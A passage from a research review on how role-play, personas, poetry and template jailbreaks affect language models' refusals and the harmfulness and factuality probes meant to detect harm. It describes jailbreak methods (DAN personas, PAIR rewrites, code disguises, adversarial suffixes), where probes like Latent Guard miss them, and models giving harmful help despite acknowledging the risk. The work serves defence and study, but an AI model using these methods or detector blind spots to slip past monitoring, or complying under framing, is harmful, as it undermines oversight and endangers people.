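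It is also unclear what the heads respond to. The researchers suspected that the three heads in layer 15 distinguish acting out a scenario from analyzing it, so they compared prompts that differed only in that instruction. On a sample of 32 requests, Llama refused every time when told to carry out the activity, and gave harmful help in 53% to 81% of cases when told to analyze it. Moving the heads' outputs from the "carry out" prompts to the "analyze" prompts cut harmful help by 44 to 59 percentage points, which seemed to support the idea. But moving them between two differently worded instructions to analyze also had an effect, lowering harmful help by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25 in another. The heads may respond to differences in wording that only partly match the difference between acting and analyzing.

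The researchers also didn't find a path by which the effect passes from one component to another. Replacing the layer 10 MLP and the layer 12 heads together had more effect than replacing either alone, but the MLP does not seem to act through the heads. Its effect was undiminished when the researchers replaced its output and held the heads at their original values. They also couldn't show that any of these components works by weakening the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the activations.

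Earlier stages of the project had used at least 230 of the 258 test requests. The effects still held for requests that were not used to select the components, but the same heads may not matter in another model, or even in another wrapper.

### Does literary style hide the harm?

The wrappers in these experiments leave the request intact, whereas turning a prompt into a poem rewrites the request itself. Sorokoletova and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to turn 1,197 harmful prose prompts from a public safety benchmark into poems. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe replies to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems. The poems were 3.3 times as long on average, so they differed in more than style. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that folktales succeeded slightly more often than poems, which makes the result relevant to fiction too.

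To test which poetic features matter, the researchers took 30 matched pairs and removed poetic devices from the poems or added them to the prose. No single device was decisive. Removing rhyme moved 5 of 30 successful poems towards refusal, and adding rhyme moved 7 of 30 refused prose versions towards an unsafe reply. But making those seven rhyme had required replacing blunt words with softer synonyms, and the researchers attribute the change to the vocabulary. Moving explicitly harmful terms from the prose back into the poems also changed the outcomes, while exchanging fairly neutral words did not. Vocabulary seems to be only part of the cause, since, according to the researchers, successful poems combine milder words with an accumulation of unusual features.

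This is close to mismatched generalization, because the model's refusal depends partly on familiar wording. A probe that misses a poem may be responding to its milder vocabulary rather than its form, as with the quietly worded story in the earlier worked example.

Sorokoletova and colleagues then examined attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one. They recorded these weights while Qwen3 wrote the first 50 tokens of each reply, and reduced them to 72 numbers. Each number gives the average attention to one kind of prompt token, such as figurative language, harmful content or punctuation, in one group of layers and at one stage of the reply. A linear classifier using these numbers distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Other classifiers predicted whether the reply would be unsafe with only 67% accuracy on prose and 66% on poems.

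The poetry experiment can't show whether the model overlooks the harm in a poem, because all the prompts are harmful and the safety labels apply only to the replies. A model that recognized the harm in every poem and answered half of them anyway could produce the same results. The researchers still come close to concluding that the model recognizes a poem but misses its harm when they describe the effects of poetic form as largely independent of harmful-content detection. Testing for recognition of harm would require harmless poems on the same subjects.

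Even the recognition of format may be shallow. The classifier relied most heavily on attention to punctuation and to function words such as "the" and "of". Prompt length may also have helped it, since a head's attention weights add up to one and the average token therefore gets less attention in a longer prompt. The classifier shows that poems and prose produce different attention patterns, but it doesn't show that the model represents a text as a poem.

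### Complying despite an acknowledged risk

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers have another way to check whether the models overlook the harm. *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin and colleagues, 2026) observed, according to Chowdhury and colleagues, that models playing a role can give harmful help even when they acknowledge the safety risk in their reasoning. The paper's title attributes such jailbreaks to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse themselves from standards they otherwise hold. The comparison with people describes the behavior but doesn't establish that a similar process produces it in a language model.

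In these cases, the model can state the risk and still follow the role's instructions, which fits competing objectives better than a simple failure to notice harm. The cases also fit a narrower form of mismatched generalization, in which the model recognizes the harm in an unfamiliar setting but its training to refuse doesn't carry over. However, a model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what it computes, so a sentence about risk doesn't show how strongly the activations represent harm or whether a probe would detect it.

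Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't reliably restore refusal either. When Chowdhury and colleagues let Qwen3 do this with wrapped requests, the rate of harmful help fell only from 97.4% to 91.6% on AdvBench and from 88.9% to 88.6% on HarmBench. The drop on AdvBench may overstate the benefit, because the judges received an empty answer whenever the model ran out of space before it finished reasoning.

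## Does the model still register harm when the request is framed?

Only a model's activations can show whether there is a harm signal for a probe to detect, even if its written reasoning mentions a risk. Several teams have looked for that signal in jailbroken models, and their results appear to conflict. In some experiments jailbreaks lower the harmfulness score, while in others the score stays high even as the model complies. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments measure different tokens, but some remains when the tokens are the same.

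Here, a model "registers harm" if its activations on a harmful request resemble those on other harmful requests more than those on harmless ones. Researchers often call this the model's "belief" or "perception" of harm, but the measurement doesn't show that the model is aware of anything.

### Jailbreaks lower a harmfulness score

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tried 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests with four open chat models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one, keeping most of the words and the sentence structure. They then computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the mean activations for the harmful and harmless requests. They took the activations from a middle layer, at the chat-template tag that marks the end of the user's instruction.

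Their score is the cosine similarity between a token's activations and this direction, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In their example of a plain harmful request to Vicuna 13B, the score starts low, rises steeply towards the end of the instruction and is still high as the refusal begins. When a jailbreak succeeds, the score at the end of the instruction is much lower. The average drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

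The jailbreaks with the largest drops don't succeed most often, which suggests that the drop isn't what makes jailbreaks work. The largest drops came from two jailbreaks that hide the harmful question among harmless writing tasks. Depending on the model, one succeeded in 65% to 80% of cases and the other in 30% to 63%. In Qwen1.5 14B, a persona jailbreak that casts the model as the user's evil confidant lowered the score less but succeeded in 97% of cases.

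Where the activations were measured may explain some of this. Both of the jailbreaks with the largest drops end with a harmless task, so the tag comes just after an innocent request. When Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with activations averaged over all the instruction tokens, the drop was smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

They measured the drop only on successful jailbreaks, so we can't tell whether the score stayed higher when the same jailbreak failed. They also didn't score harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks. The drop corresponds to bF + bHF in the earlier formula, so it could be a shift common to harmful and harmless requests, a smaller gap between their scores, or both.

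Different types of jailbreak change the model's activations in partly similar ways. For each type, the researchers averaged the change it caused, then subtracted this average vector from the model's activations as it processed successful jailbreaks of various types. With most of these vectors, fewer than 5% of the jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. One candidate for the shared component is a weaker harm signal, but the evidence for it is correlational, and the researchers conclude that it may not be the only mechanism.

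### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Ball and colleagues checked that their direction represented harmfulness by adding it to the activations for harmless questions, which made the models refuse to answer. Adding a refusal direction would have had the same effect. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell harmfulness and refusal directions apart in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

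A chat template adds a few tokens after the user's message, and the last of these introduce the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template. The model has processed the entire request by both points, but when they removed the template tokens after the instruction, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Part of the refusal seems to form only as the model processes the template.

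Harm and refusal usually go together, so finding out what each token encodes requires cases where they come apart. The researchers first computed mean activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then looked at harmful requests that it accepted and harmless requests that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" financial options. For each one they calculated

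s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless)

where cos is the cosine similarity and h is the activation vector. A positive s means that the request is closer to the refused harmful group. If a token encodes harm, s should be positive for the accepted harmful requests and negative for the refused harmless ones. If it encodes refusal, the signs should be the other way round.

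On average, the signs followed harm at the last instruction token and refusal at the last template token. The refusal pattern appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the two tokens before the end of the instruction and the template tokens between the last instruction token and the last template token. None of these showed the harm pattern in all three models.

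The datasets could explain part of the pattern. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words, and the harmless mean also included accepted questions from XSTest. Similar phrasing could therefore place the refused requests closer to that mean. It wouldn't easily explain why they move to the other side a few tokens later, at the end of the template.

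### The reply-inversion test

The same team computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. The two directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yet adding either one to harmless requests can make a model refuse. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases, and adding the refusal direction did so in up to 100%.

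To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model should reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, which means the correct answer for a harmful request isn't a refusal. For a harmless request, the model normally replies "No". A direction that makes the request seem harmful should change the reply to "Certainly", while one that only makes refusal more likely should leave it at "No".

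Adding the harmfulness direction changed the models' replies from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the models answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the models answer a question about harm.

The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is also a word of refusal. Adding a direction that promotes such words would keep the reply at "No" even if it also changed the model's assessment of harm. Zhao and colleagues also added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all the input tokens because it had almost no effect when added to the instruction alone. They worded the question differently for different models, since small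 models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

Another experiment supports the separation without relying on these edits. The researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm score at the last instruction token hardly changed.

These results make the drop that Ball and colleagues observed less surprising. They measured at a tag in the template, where refusal influences the activations more than harm does. A successful jailbreak removes the refusal, which could lower the score there even if the harm signal at the request is unchanged. Because they were aware of this possibility, they repeated the analysis with all the instruction tokens. The drop was smaller in most models, which fits this explanation, but it did not disappear, so position alone may not account for it.

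### Detecting template jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues turned the score s into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages s over all layers at the last instruction token and flags the request if the result is positive. Its two means come from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify unsafe content, on prompts that had successfully jailbroken each model:

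| Jailbreaks flagged | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, Latent Guard | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Templates, Llama Guard 3 | 76.0% | 50.0% | 91.4% |
| Persuasion, Latent Guard | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Persuasion, Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 6.8% | 17.8% |
| Suffixes, Latent Guard | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Suffixes, Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 99.2% | 97.8% |

A template jailbreak inserts the request into a fixed text, a persuasion jailbreak rewrites the request to sound reasonable, and a suffix jailbreak adds a string of mostly meaningless tokens after the request, which an algorithm has optimized to stop the model refusing. On the two Llama models, Latent Guard caught every template jailbreak but missed 35% to 58% of the persuasive rewrites. On Qwen2, it missed almost half of the templates and did better on persuasion.

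The template figures don't isolate the effect of role-play, because Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of the templates assign a role or tell a story. The templates come from GPTFuzzer, a 2023 project on generating jailbreaks automatically. The one template they print assigns the model a brash comic persona and puts the request at the end.

They also don't report how often Latent Guard flags harmless requests in the same templates, and a detector that flagged everything in them would also get 100%. The printed persona calls for insults and lies, so its wording could raise the harmfulness score whatever the request.

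Its results on other text make this worth checking. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, the Llama 2 version flagged about 65% of the safe examples. The Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions flagged only 16.5% and 19.9% of the safe examples, but they detected just 31.7% and 34.0% of the unsafe ones. On the short XSTest questions that Llama 2 had wrongly refused, the Llama 2 version raised no false alarms. The threshold that works for short, plain questions doesn't suit every kind of text, and role-play templates resemble those questions much less than most messages do.

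### Personas, rewrites and code

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison of a persona with other disguises. The researchers took the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from the last template token, as Zhao and colleagues had done. They then measured how far the activations for successful jailbreaks extend along each. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, they found three different patterns:

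| Jailbreak | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona without restrictions | High | Low |
| PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request | Low | High |
| CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task | Low | Low |

Plain harmful requests score high on both measures, and harmless requests score low on both. CodeAttack prompts lie close to the harmless requests, so they would be hard to detect with a probe that uses either direction.

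The DAN result is consistent with a persona weakening refusal while leaving the harm signal in place. It agrees with Latent Guard's success on templates in the Llama models, while PAIR resembles the persuasive rewrites that Latent Guard often missed. The difference may arise because DAN and most templates keep the harmful request's original wording, while rewriting changes it. If so, a blunt request inside a persona prompt would be easier to detect than a novelist's request that works the same content into the plot.

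There is less evidence on fictional framing. Chua and colleagues also used DeepInception, a jailbreak built on a fictional scenario, but only to test how often models comply. They didn't include it in their measurements of harmfulness and refusal.

Successful PAIR prompts score high on the refusal direction, yet Llama complies with them. A high score on this direction is therefore not enough to make Llama refuse, and PAIR is an exception to the researchers' summary that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model reads the prompt.

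The pattern is also less clear in Qwen2.5-7B. Chua and colleagues describe DAN and PAIR as moderate to high on both directions at the layer they plot, with DAN nearer to the plain harmful requests. But in their layer-by-layer analysis, they report a negative harmfulness value for PAIR in both models. The two plots use different measures, which may explain the discrepancy. CodeAttack again overlaps with harmless prompts.

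### How much of the difference survives?

All these jailbreak experiments score harmful requests without harmless ones in the same framing. Chowdhury and colleagues put matched harmful and harmless requests in their four professional role-play wrappers. They used only pairs whose harmful request the model had refused without a wrapper, and split them by whether the wrapper reversed that refusal.

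For each group they calculated two differences between mean activations:

r = plain harmful mean − plain harmless mean

d = wrapped harmful mean − wrapped harmless mean

They then measured how much of the first difference remained in the second:

ratio = (d·r) / (r·r)

A ratio of 1 means that the wrapped difference is as strong as the plain one along the original direction, and 0 means that it has no component in that direction. Suppose the plain difference is r = (4, 1) and the wrapped difference is d = (3, 2). Then d·r = 14 and r·r = 17, so the ratio is 14/17, or about 0.82.

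The researchers calculated this ratio once with activations averaged over the request tokens, which they call harmfulness retention, and once with those averaged over the assistant-start tokens, which they call refusal transfer. These are the averages over the last quarter of the layers on AdvBench. The request column covers the cases where the wrapper reversed the refusal:

| Model | Request tokens | Assistant-start tokens, refusal reversed | Assistant-start tokens, refusal retained |
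|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | No cases |

On HarmBench, the first three models had ratios of 0.79 to 0.85 at the request. At the assistant-start tokens, the ratios were 0.17 to 0.25 when the refusal was reversed and 0.35 to 0.40 when it was retained. Some groups of retained refusals were very small, one with only a single request, but the gap persisted when the researchers excluded wrappers with fewer than 20 retained refusals.

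A ratio can fall because the difference shrinks or because it changes direction. On AdvBench, the difference in the four models kept 88% to 99% of its length at the request and 17% to 29% at the assistant-start tokens, where it also turned further from its original direction.

Even when the model still refused, the ratio at the assistant-start tokens was only about 0.3, so a model can evidently refuse with much less of this difference than a plain request produces. A probe trained on plain requests at these tokens might therefore miss even some wrapped requests that the model refuses.

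The high ratio at the request is weaker evidence that the model recognizes harm than it seems. The model processes text from left to right, so the closing instructions can't affect the activations at the request or lower this ratio, even though they greatly increase harmful help. The harmful and harmless requests also contain different words, so their activations would differ somewhat even if the model didn't recognize harm. The assistant-start tokens are identical for both requests, so any difference there must come from earlier tokens.

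The low ratio at the assistant-start tokens is also partly expected. In plain form, the model refuses the harmful request and usually answers the harmless one, so the difference between them includes refusal. If a wrapper makes the model answer both, that part of the difference should disappear. For the Llama and Qwen models, the system message also changed between plain and wrapped prompts, which could have affected the ratios, but Gemma had no such change and shows the same pattern.

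Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the lost difference matters by adding r − d back to the activations at the assistant-start tokens. At the best layer and strength, this made Llama refuse every request under every wrapper. In Qwen3, the effect depended heavily on the wrapper. On AdvBench, the edit raised refusal by 100 points with the historical wrapper and by 0.2 points with the military one. The researchers used the same requests to build and test the edit, so they treat these results as exploratory.

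In a related experiment, shifting the activations at the assistant-start tokens towards their average without the scenario increased refusals of harmless requests too, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. These activations clearly influence refusal, but shifting them this way doesn't restore a selective response to harm.

### Why a surviving difference may not trigger a probe

If a probe uses the plain difference r as its weights, the average gap between its harmful and harmless scores is r·r on plain requests and d·r on wrapped requests. The ratio is therefore the share of the gap that remains after wrapping. In the earlier formula, this share is (bH + bHF)/bH if the paired requests are equally dark. A ratio of 0.8 means that the gap has shrunk by a fifth.

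However, a shift shared by all the scores cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio doesn't show whether the scores are still on the right side of a fixed threshold.

Suppose plain harmful requests score +2 on average, plain harmless ones score −2, and the threshold is 0. With a ratio of 0.8, the gap falls from 4 to 3.2. These are the wrapped averages for three possible shifts in the harmless score:

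| Shift | Wrapped harmful | Wrapped harmless | Result on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.2 | −2 | Both correct |
| −3 | −1.8 | −5 | Miss |
| +3 | +4.2 | +1 | False alarm |

Chowdhury and colleagues don't report the separate average scores that would show which row is closest to their wrappers.

Averages also leave out how much individual requests vary. If the scores in each group in the example follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC on wrapped requests is about 0.99. With a standard deviation of 3, it falls to about 0.77, though the ratio is still 0.8. If wrappers differ in how far they shift the scores, they will add to this variation.

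Latent Guard's results have the opposite limitation. They show how many framed harmful requests exceed a fixed threshold, but not how many harmless requests in the same frames do. The crossed test of goal and framing would give both figures.

### Token position, layer and training examples

The four teams made different choices about where to measure harm and what to compare it with:

| Study | Tokens used for harm | Layers | Harmless examples |
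|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | End-of-instruction tag, or all instruction tokens | Middle layer | Rewrites of the harmful requests |
| Zhao and colleagues | Last instruction token | Average of all | Ordinary instructions and XSTest questions |
| Chua and colleagues | Last instruction token | Mainly layer 27 in Llama | Ordinary chat requests |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | All request tokens | Last quarter | Handwritten counterparts |

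The last instruction token suits a plain request, but in a wrapped prompt it may fall outside the request. All four of Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers end with rules for the answer, so Latent Guard would compute its score at the last token of those rules. The score would reflect the request's harmfulness only if the harm signal carried over to that token.

The model can still register harm a short distance after the harmful request. In a suffix jailbreak, the last instruction token is part of the meaningless suffix, yet Latent Guard flagged 91% to 100% of these prompts. The signal may be weaker after a long set of rules or an unrelated task. The two jailbreaks that lowered Ball and colleagues' score the most both end with an unrelated task, although that score was measured at the template tag just after the task rather than at the last instruction token.

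Averaging over the request tokens avoids the problem in an experiment, where the researchers know which words they put inside the wrapper. A deployed probe receives a single message that doesn't mark where the request starts and ends. Probes that score every token and use the highest scores or a sliding window could respond to the request anywhere in the message, as long as the wrapper hasn't pushed the request's scores below the threshold.

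The choice of layer also affects what a probe detects. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in layers 20 to 28. A probe trained near layer 12 is more likely to mix the two, so it could lose part of its signal when a persona suppresses refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions stay nearly perpendicular through most of the network, so a layer that works well in one model may not suit the other. The attack patterns varied less across layers. In Llama, DAN prompts kept a positive harmfulness value from layer 12 to layer 28, while CodeAttack prompts stayed near zero.

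The examples used to find the direction matter too, because even within one model the harmfulness direction varies with the category of harm. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues found that the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. When they repeated the reply-inversion test on harmful requests from the hate, harassment and violence category, subtracting the category's own direction made the model answer "No" every time, while subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time. A low score on one harmfulness direction may therefore mean only that the request involves another kind of harm.

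Adding examples from the domain being tested can help a great deal. The Qwen2 version of Latent Guard initially caught 21.5% of the sexual content in a set of texts that OpenAI published for testing content moderation. With a small number of these examples, such as 50, it caught 94.1%. Detecting harm in stories may also require examples from stories, but the researchers didn't test this.

Differences in style between the harmful and harmless examples can also distort the result. Chua and colleagues used blunt requests from AdvBench as harmful examples and ordinary chat conversations from UltraChat as harmless ones. Their harmfulness direction may therefore reflect bluntness as well as harm. They suggest that PAIR scores low because its rewrites resemble educational questions. The low score could mean that the model no longer registers the harm, or only that the request is no longer blunt.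 Scoring PAIR-style rewrites of harmless requests, with a direction derived from matched pairs, would help distinguish the two explanations.

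## Why does playing a role change what the model represents?

A rewritten request may get a lower harmfulness score just because its wording changed. But a probe's score can also change when the scored words stay the same and only the preceding conversation differs. In the clearest cases, role-play reverses the rankings that factuality probes produce. This may be because the activations reflect the character whose lines the model is producing, or because the probes never measured factuality.

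### The role-play account

Before any chat training, a language model learns to continue text in ways that resemble its training data. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses this to explain how chat assistants behave. A hidden introduction describes one speaker as a helpful, knowledgeable assistant, so the most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say. The model gives "Paris" as the capital of France because that answer fits the part. If the conversation turns into a lovers' quarrel, a jealous reply may fit better, since jealous lovers are common in novels and scripts.

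A model doesn't have to settle on one character, whereas an actor usually studies one part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a player of 20 questions who never chooses an object. The model can give consistent answers and then name an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. Similarly, a conversation narrows down the characters the model could be playing without necessarily leaving only one.

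This account describes behavior, mainly that of models without chat training, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. Predicting how probes behave requires a further assumption. To write a character's next line, the model has to compute what that character would say, so its activations may carry information about what is true or right from the character's point of view. A probe that picks up this information would score the same claim differently depending on who is speaking.

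### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen, Li, Shanahan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such changes, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?". The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half. They ran each question through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer token. This gave them activations for both the true and the false answer to every question, whichever one the model would have chosen.

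A logistic regression, which is a linear probe with a sigmoid on its output, learned to tell true answers from false ones. The researchers trained it on 90% of the general questions and kept the rest for testing. To summarize the results, they subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's score for each question and added up the differences:

margin = Σ (score of true answer − score of false answer)

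Suppose the true answers to two questions score +3 and +1, and the false ones score −2 and −1. The margin is 5 + 2 = 7. If a conversation swaps the two scores for each question, the margin becomes −7. If it instead raises all four scores by 2, the margin stays at 7. A negative margin therefore indicates a reversal, not a shift common to all the scores.

### Opposite day

In the first test, a short game, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply plays along by denying that it is opposite day, and two example questions with false answers follow. The gap between true and false answers to new questions shrank considerably after the announcement and was negative after the examples.

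A direction derived from yes/no questions about ethics also reversed in the same test. Both reversals appeared in another open model, Qwen3 14B, though less clearly.

These probes had probably learned to detect which answer was appropriate in the conversation. That is the true or ethical answer in ordinary chat and the false or unethical one on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the factuality probe's training data and labelled the answers by the real facts. A probe that detected only appropriateness would now get half of its training examples wrong. The researchers used this improved probe in the longer conversations.

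### Conversations with a part for the model

The researchers used two scripted conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published exchange about whether a chatbot is conscious. In the other, the model's character praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers inserted each script as though the conversation had taken place, then asked general questions and questions on its topic.

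By the end of the consciousness conversation, the probe still separated true from false answers to the general questions, but it ranked false answers above true ones on the topical questions. The conversation also lowered the scores of all the answers somewhat. The extra training data had not made the probe stable, and a probe trained without it gave broadly similar results.

Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. This is the share it answered correctly:

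| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The "correct" answers about consciousness assume that the model has no conscious experience, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions have clearer answers, and Gemma got them all wrong after the role-play.

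The scores changed in much the same way when the researchers held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma as when they replayed the script, so the change doesn't depend on whether Gemma wrote the conversation itself. In another script, where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. That is hard to explain as a lasting change in what the model has learned about itself.

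Changing the model's role could also partly undo the reversal. The researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The topical margin recovered much of the way but remained below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin on general questions fell. Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so a probe's scores can evidently get worse without any visible change in the answers.

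The effect seems to depend on the model's size. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, perhaps because it makes less use of a long conversation. Three sizes from one family are too few to predict what happens in much larger models, but these results don't suggest that probes become more stable as models grow.

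### Playing a character and telling a story

Lampinen and colleagues also tested explicit fiction. In these tests, the user asked for a science-fiction story, the model's turn contained one, and the questions followed. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the scores. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversations did.

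In persona framing, the user's next question goes to the character, while in fictional framing it goes to the assistant that wrote the story. If the model's activations depend on who is currently speaking, a persona should disturb a probe more than a story with the same content. For example, a user who has spent an hour talking to a cult leader persona would pose more of a problem than a novelist who asks for a scene about a cult leader.

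However, the comparison rests on two stories, and fiction is not the only way they differ from the conversations. The model's lines in the conversations make claims about the topic over several turns, while each story is a single reply. A fairer test would use the same claims and the same number of words, once as the model's own lines and once as a character's lines in a story.

The questions also came after the stories had ended, when the model was answering as the assistant again. The results therefore provide little evidence about its activations while it was writing a character's dialogue, and a response-side probe would score the tokens of that dialogue. The argument between two copies of a model suggests that the scores can change quickly when the speaker changes, and the same could happen each time a story switches from the narrator to a villain.

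This evidence is only suggestive for harmfulness, because the long conversations tested only factuality and the ethics direction was tested only on opposite day. A persona may also affect the model's representation of harm differently from its representation of truth. A flat-earther and an ordinary assistant disagree about the shape of the earth, so the role changes which answer counts as right. A fictional poisoner can agree with an assistant about how a poison works, so the role changes only whether explaining it is in character. A probe that partly tracks what an assistant would decline to say might therefore score the poisoner's explanation as less harmful, while one that detects dangerous content might not. Professional role-play wrappers preserved most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the request tokens, which is a much milder change than a reversal.

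### How far a role moves the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured activations in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while prompting them to play 275 roles, from lawyers and tutors to ghosts and swarms. The models answered the same 240 questions for each role, under five different prompts. The researchers then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the replies in which the model adopted the role, to get one vector per role.

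In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction that ran from bards, tricksters and ghosts at one end to consultants, reviewers and analysts at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 covering the whole range of roles, the ordinary assistant was only 0.03 from the consultant end. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's mean activation minus the mean of the role vectors, the same kind of difference of means that gives a harmfulness direction.

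In simulated conversations, coding and writing help stayed within the assistant's normal range on this axis, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved well away from it. Within the writing conversations, requests to edit or refine a text kept the model near the assistant, but requests to write in a particular voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, moved it away. So helping with fiction and taking on a character's voice seem to have different effects, even though both involve writing. This gives some independent support to the contrast between stories and roles, although the simulated writing conversations did not test fiction specifically.

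Moving away from the assistant persona is also associated with harmful replies. The researchers had a model answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful question in the next turn, using 2,750 opening turns and 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. First replies close to the assistant persona were rarely followed by harmful ones.

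A persona's distance from the assistant doesn't by itself determine how harmful the model's replies are. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. Analysts are near the assistant's end of the axis in two of the models, yet wrappers that assign similar professional roles can be very effective jailbreaks. Evidently, a persona can stop the model from refusing without moving it far along this axis.

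Experiments that directly change the activations suggest that the axis influences behavior. Persona-based jailbreaks produced harmful replies in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful replies, usually by making the model address a harmless version of the question rather than refuse.

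Lu and colleagues studied harmful replies and did not study harmfulness probes. Movement along the axis, however large, doesn't change a linear probe's score if the axis is perpendicular to the probe's weights. The axis can therefore show that a model is far from its usual character, but not whether a particular probe has become less accurate. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the more hopeful hypothesis that probes aimed at a model's persona may carry over to new situations better than probes trained on raw activations.

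### Who the model takes the user to be

The user can also be a character. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama 2 13B responds to harmful requests from different kinds of users, such as altruistic, selfish or law-abiding ones. Another model first reworded the requests to be less blatant, because Llama refused the originals.

Users gained little by describing themselves favorably. Only calling themselves curious significantly raised the response rate, and most unfavorable descriptions lowered it. Moving the model's activations away from the representation of a selfish user worked better, raising the share of requests it answered from 39% to 52%. Directly trying to increase the model's willingness to answer had a smaller effect.

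The change also seemed to affect how the model interpreted the requests. When the researchers copied the altered activations into a second prompt about the motive behind a request, the model gave more innocent explanations. For example, it described a request for misinformation as part of a "fictional study" meant to make readers think. This result is more relevant to harmfulness than the tests of factuality are, because a request that the model interprets as innocent might also get a lower harm score. But the copied activations included the vector the researchers had added, so the explanations may partly describe that vector instead of a new interpretation of the request.

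### Did the probe measure factuality at all?

The reversals may instead come from a confound, such as the answer the model is expected to give. The score would then change whenever the role changes the expected answer, even if the model's representation of the facts stays the same. Lampinen and colleagues caution against assuming that a direction keeps its meaning in every context, and their improved probe ruled out only the version of this problem that opposite day exposes. A probe could still rely, for example, on whether an answer agrees with what the model has already said.

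The two explanations predict the same errors but suggest different remedies. If the probe learned the wrong feature, training it on better examples should fix the errors. If the role changes how the model represents the facts, there may be no fixed direction that works for every role.

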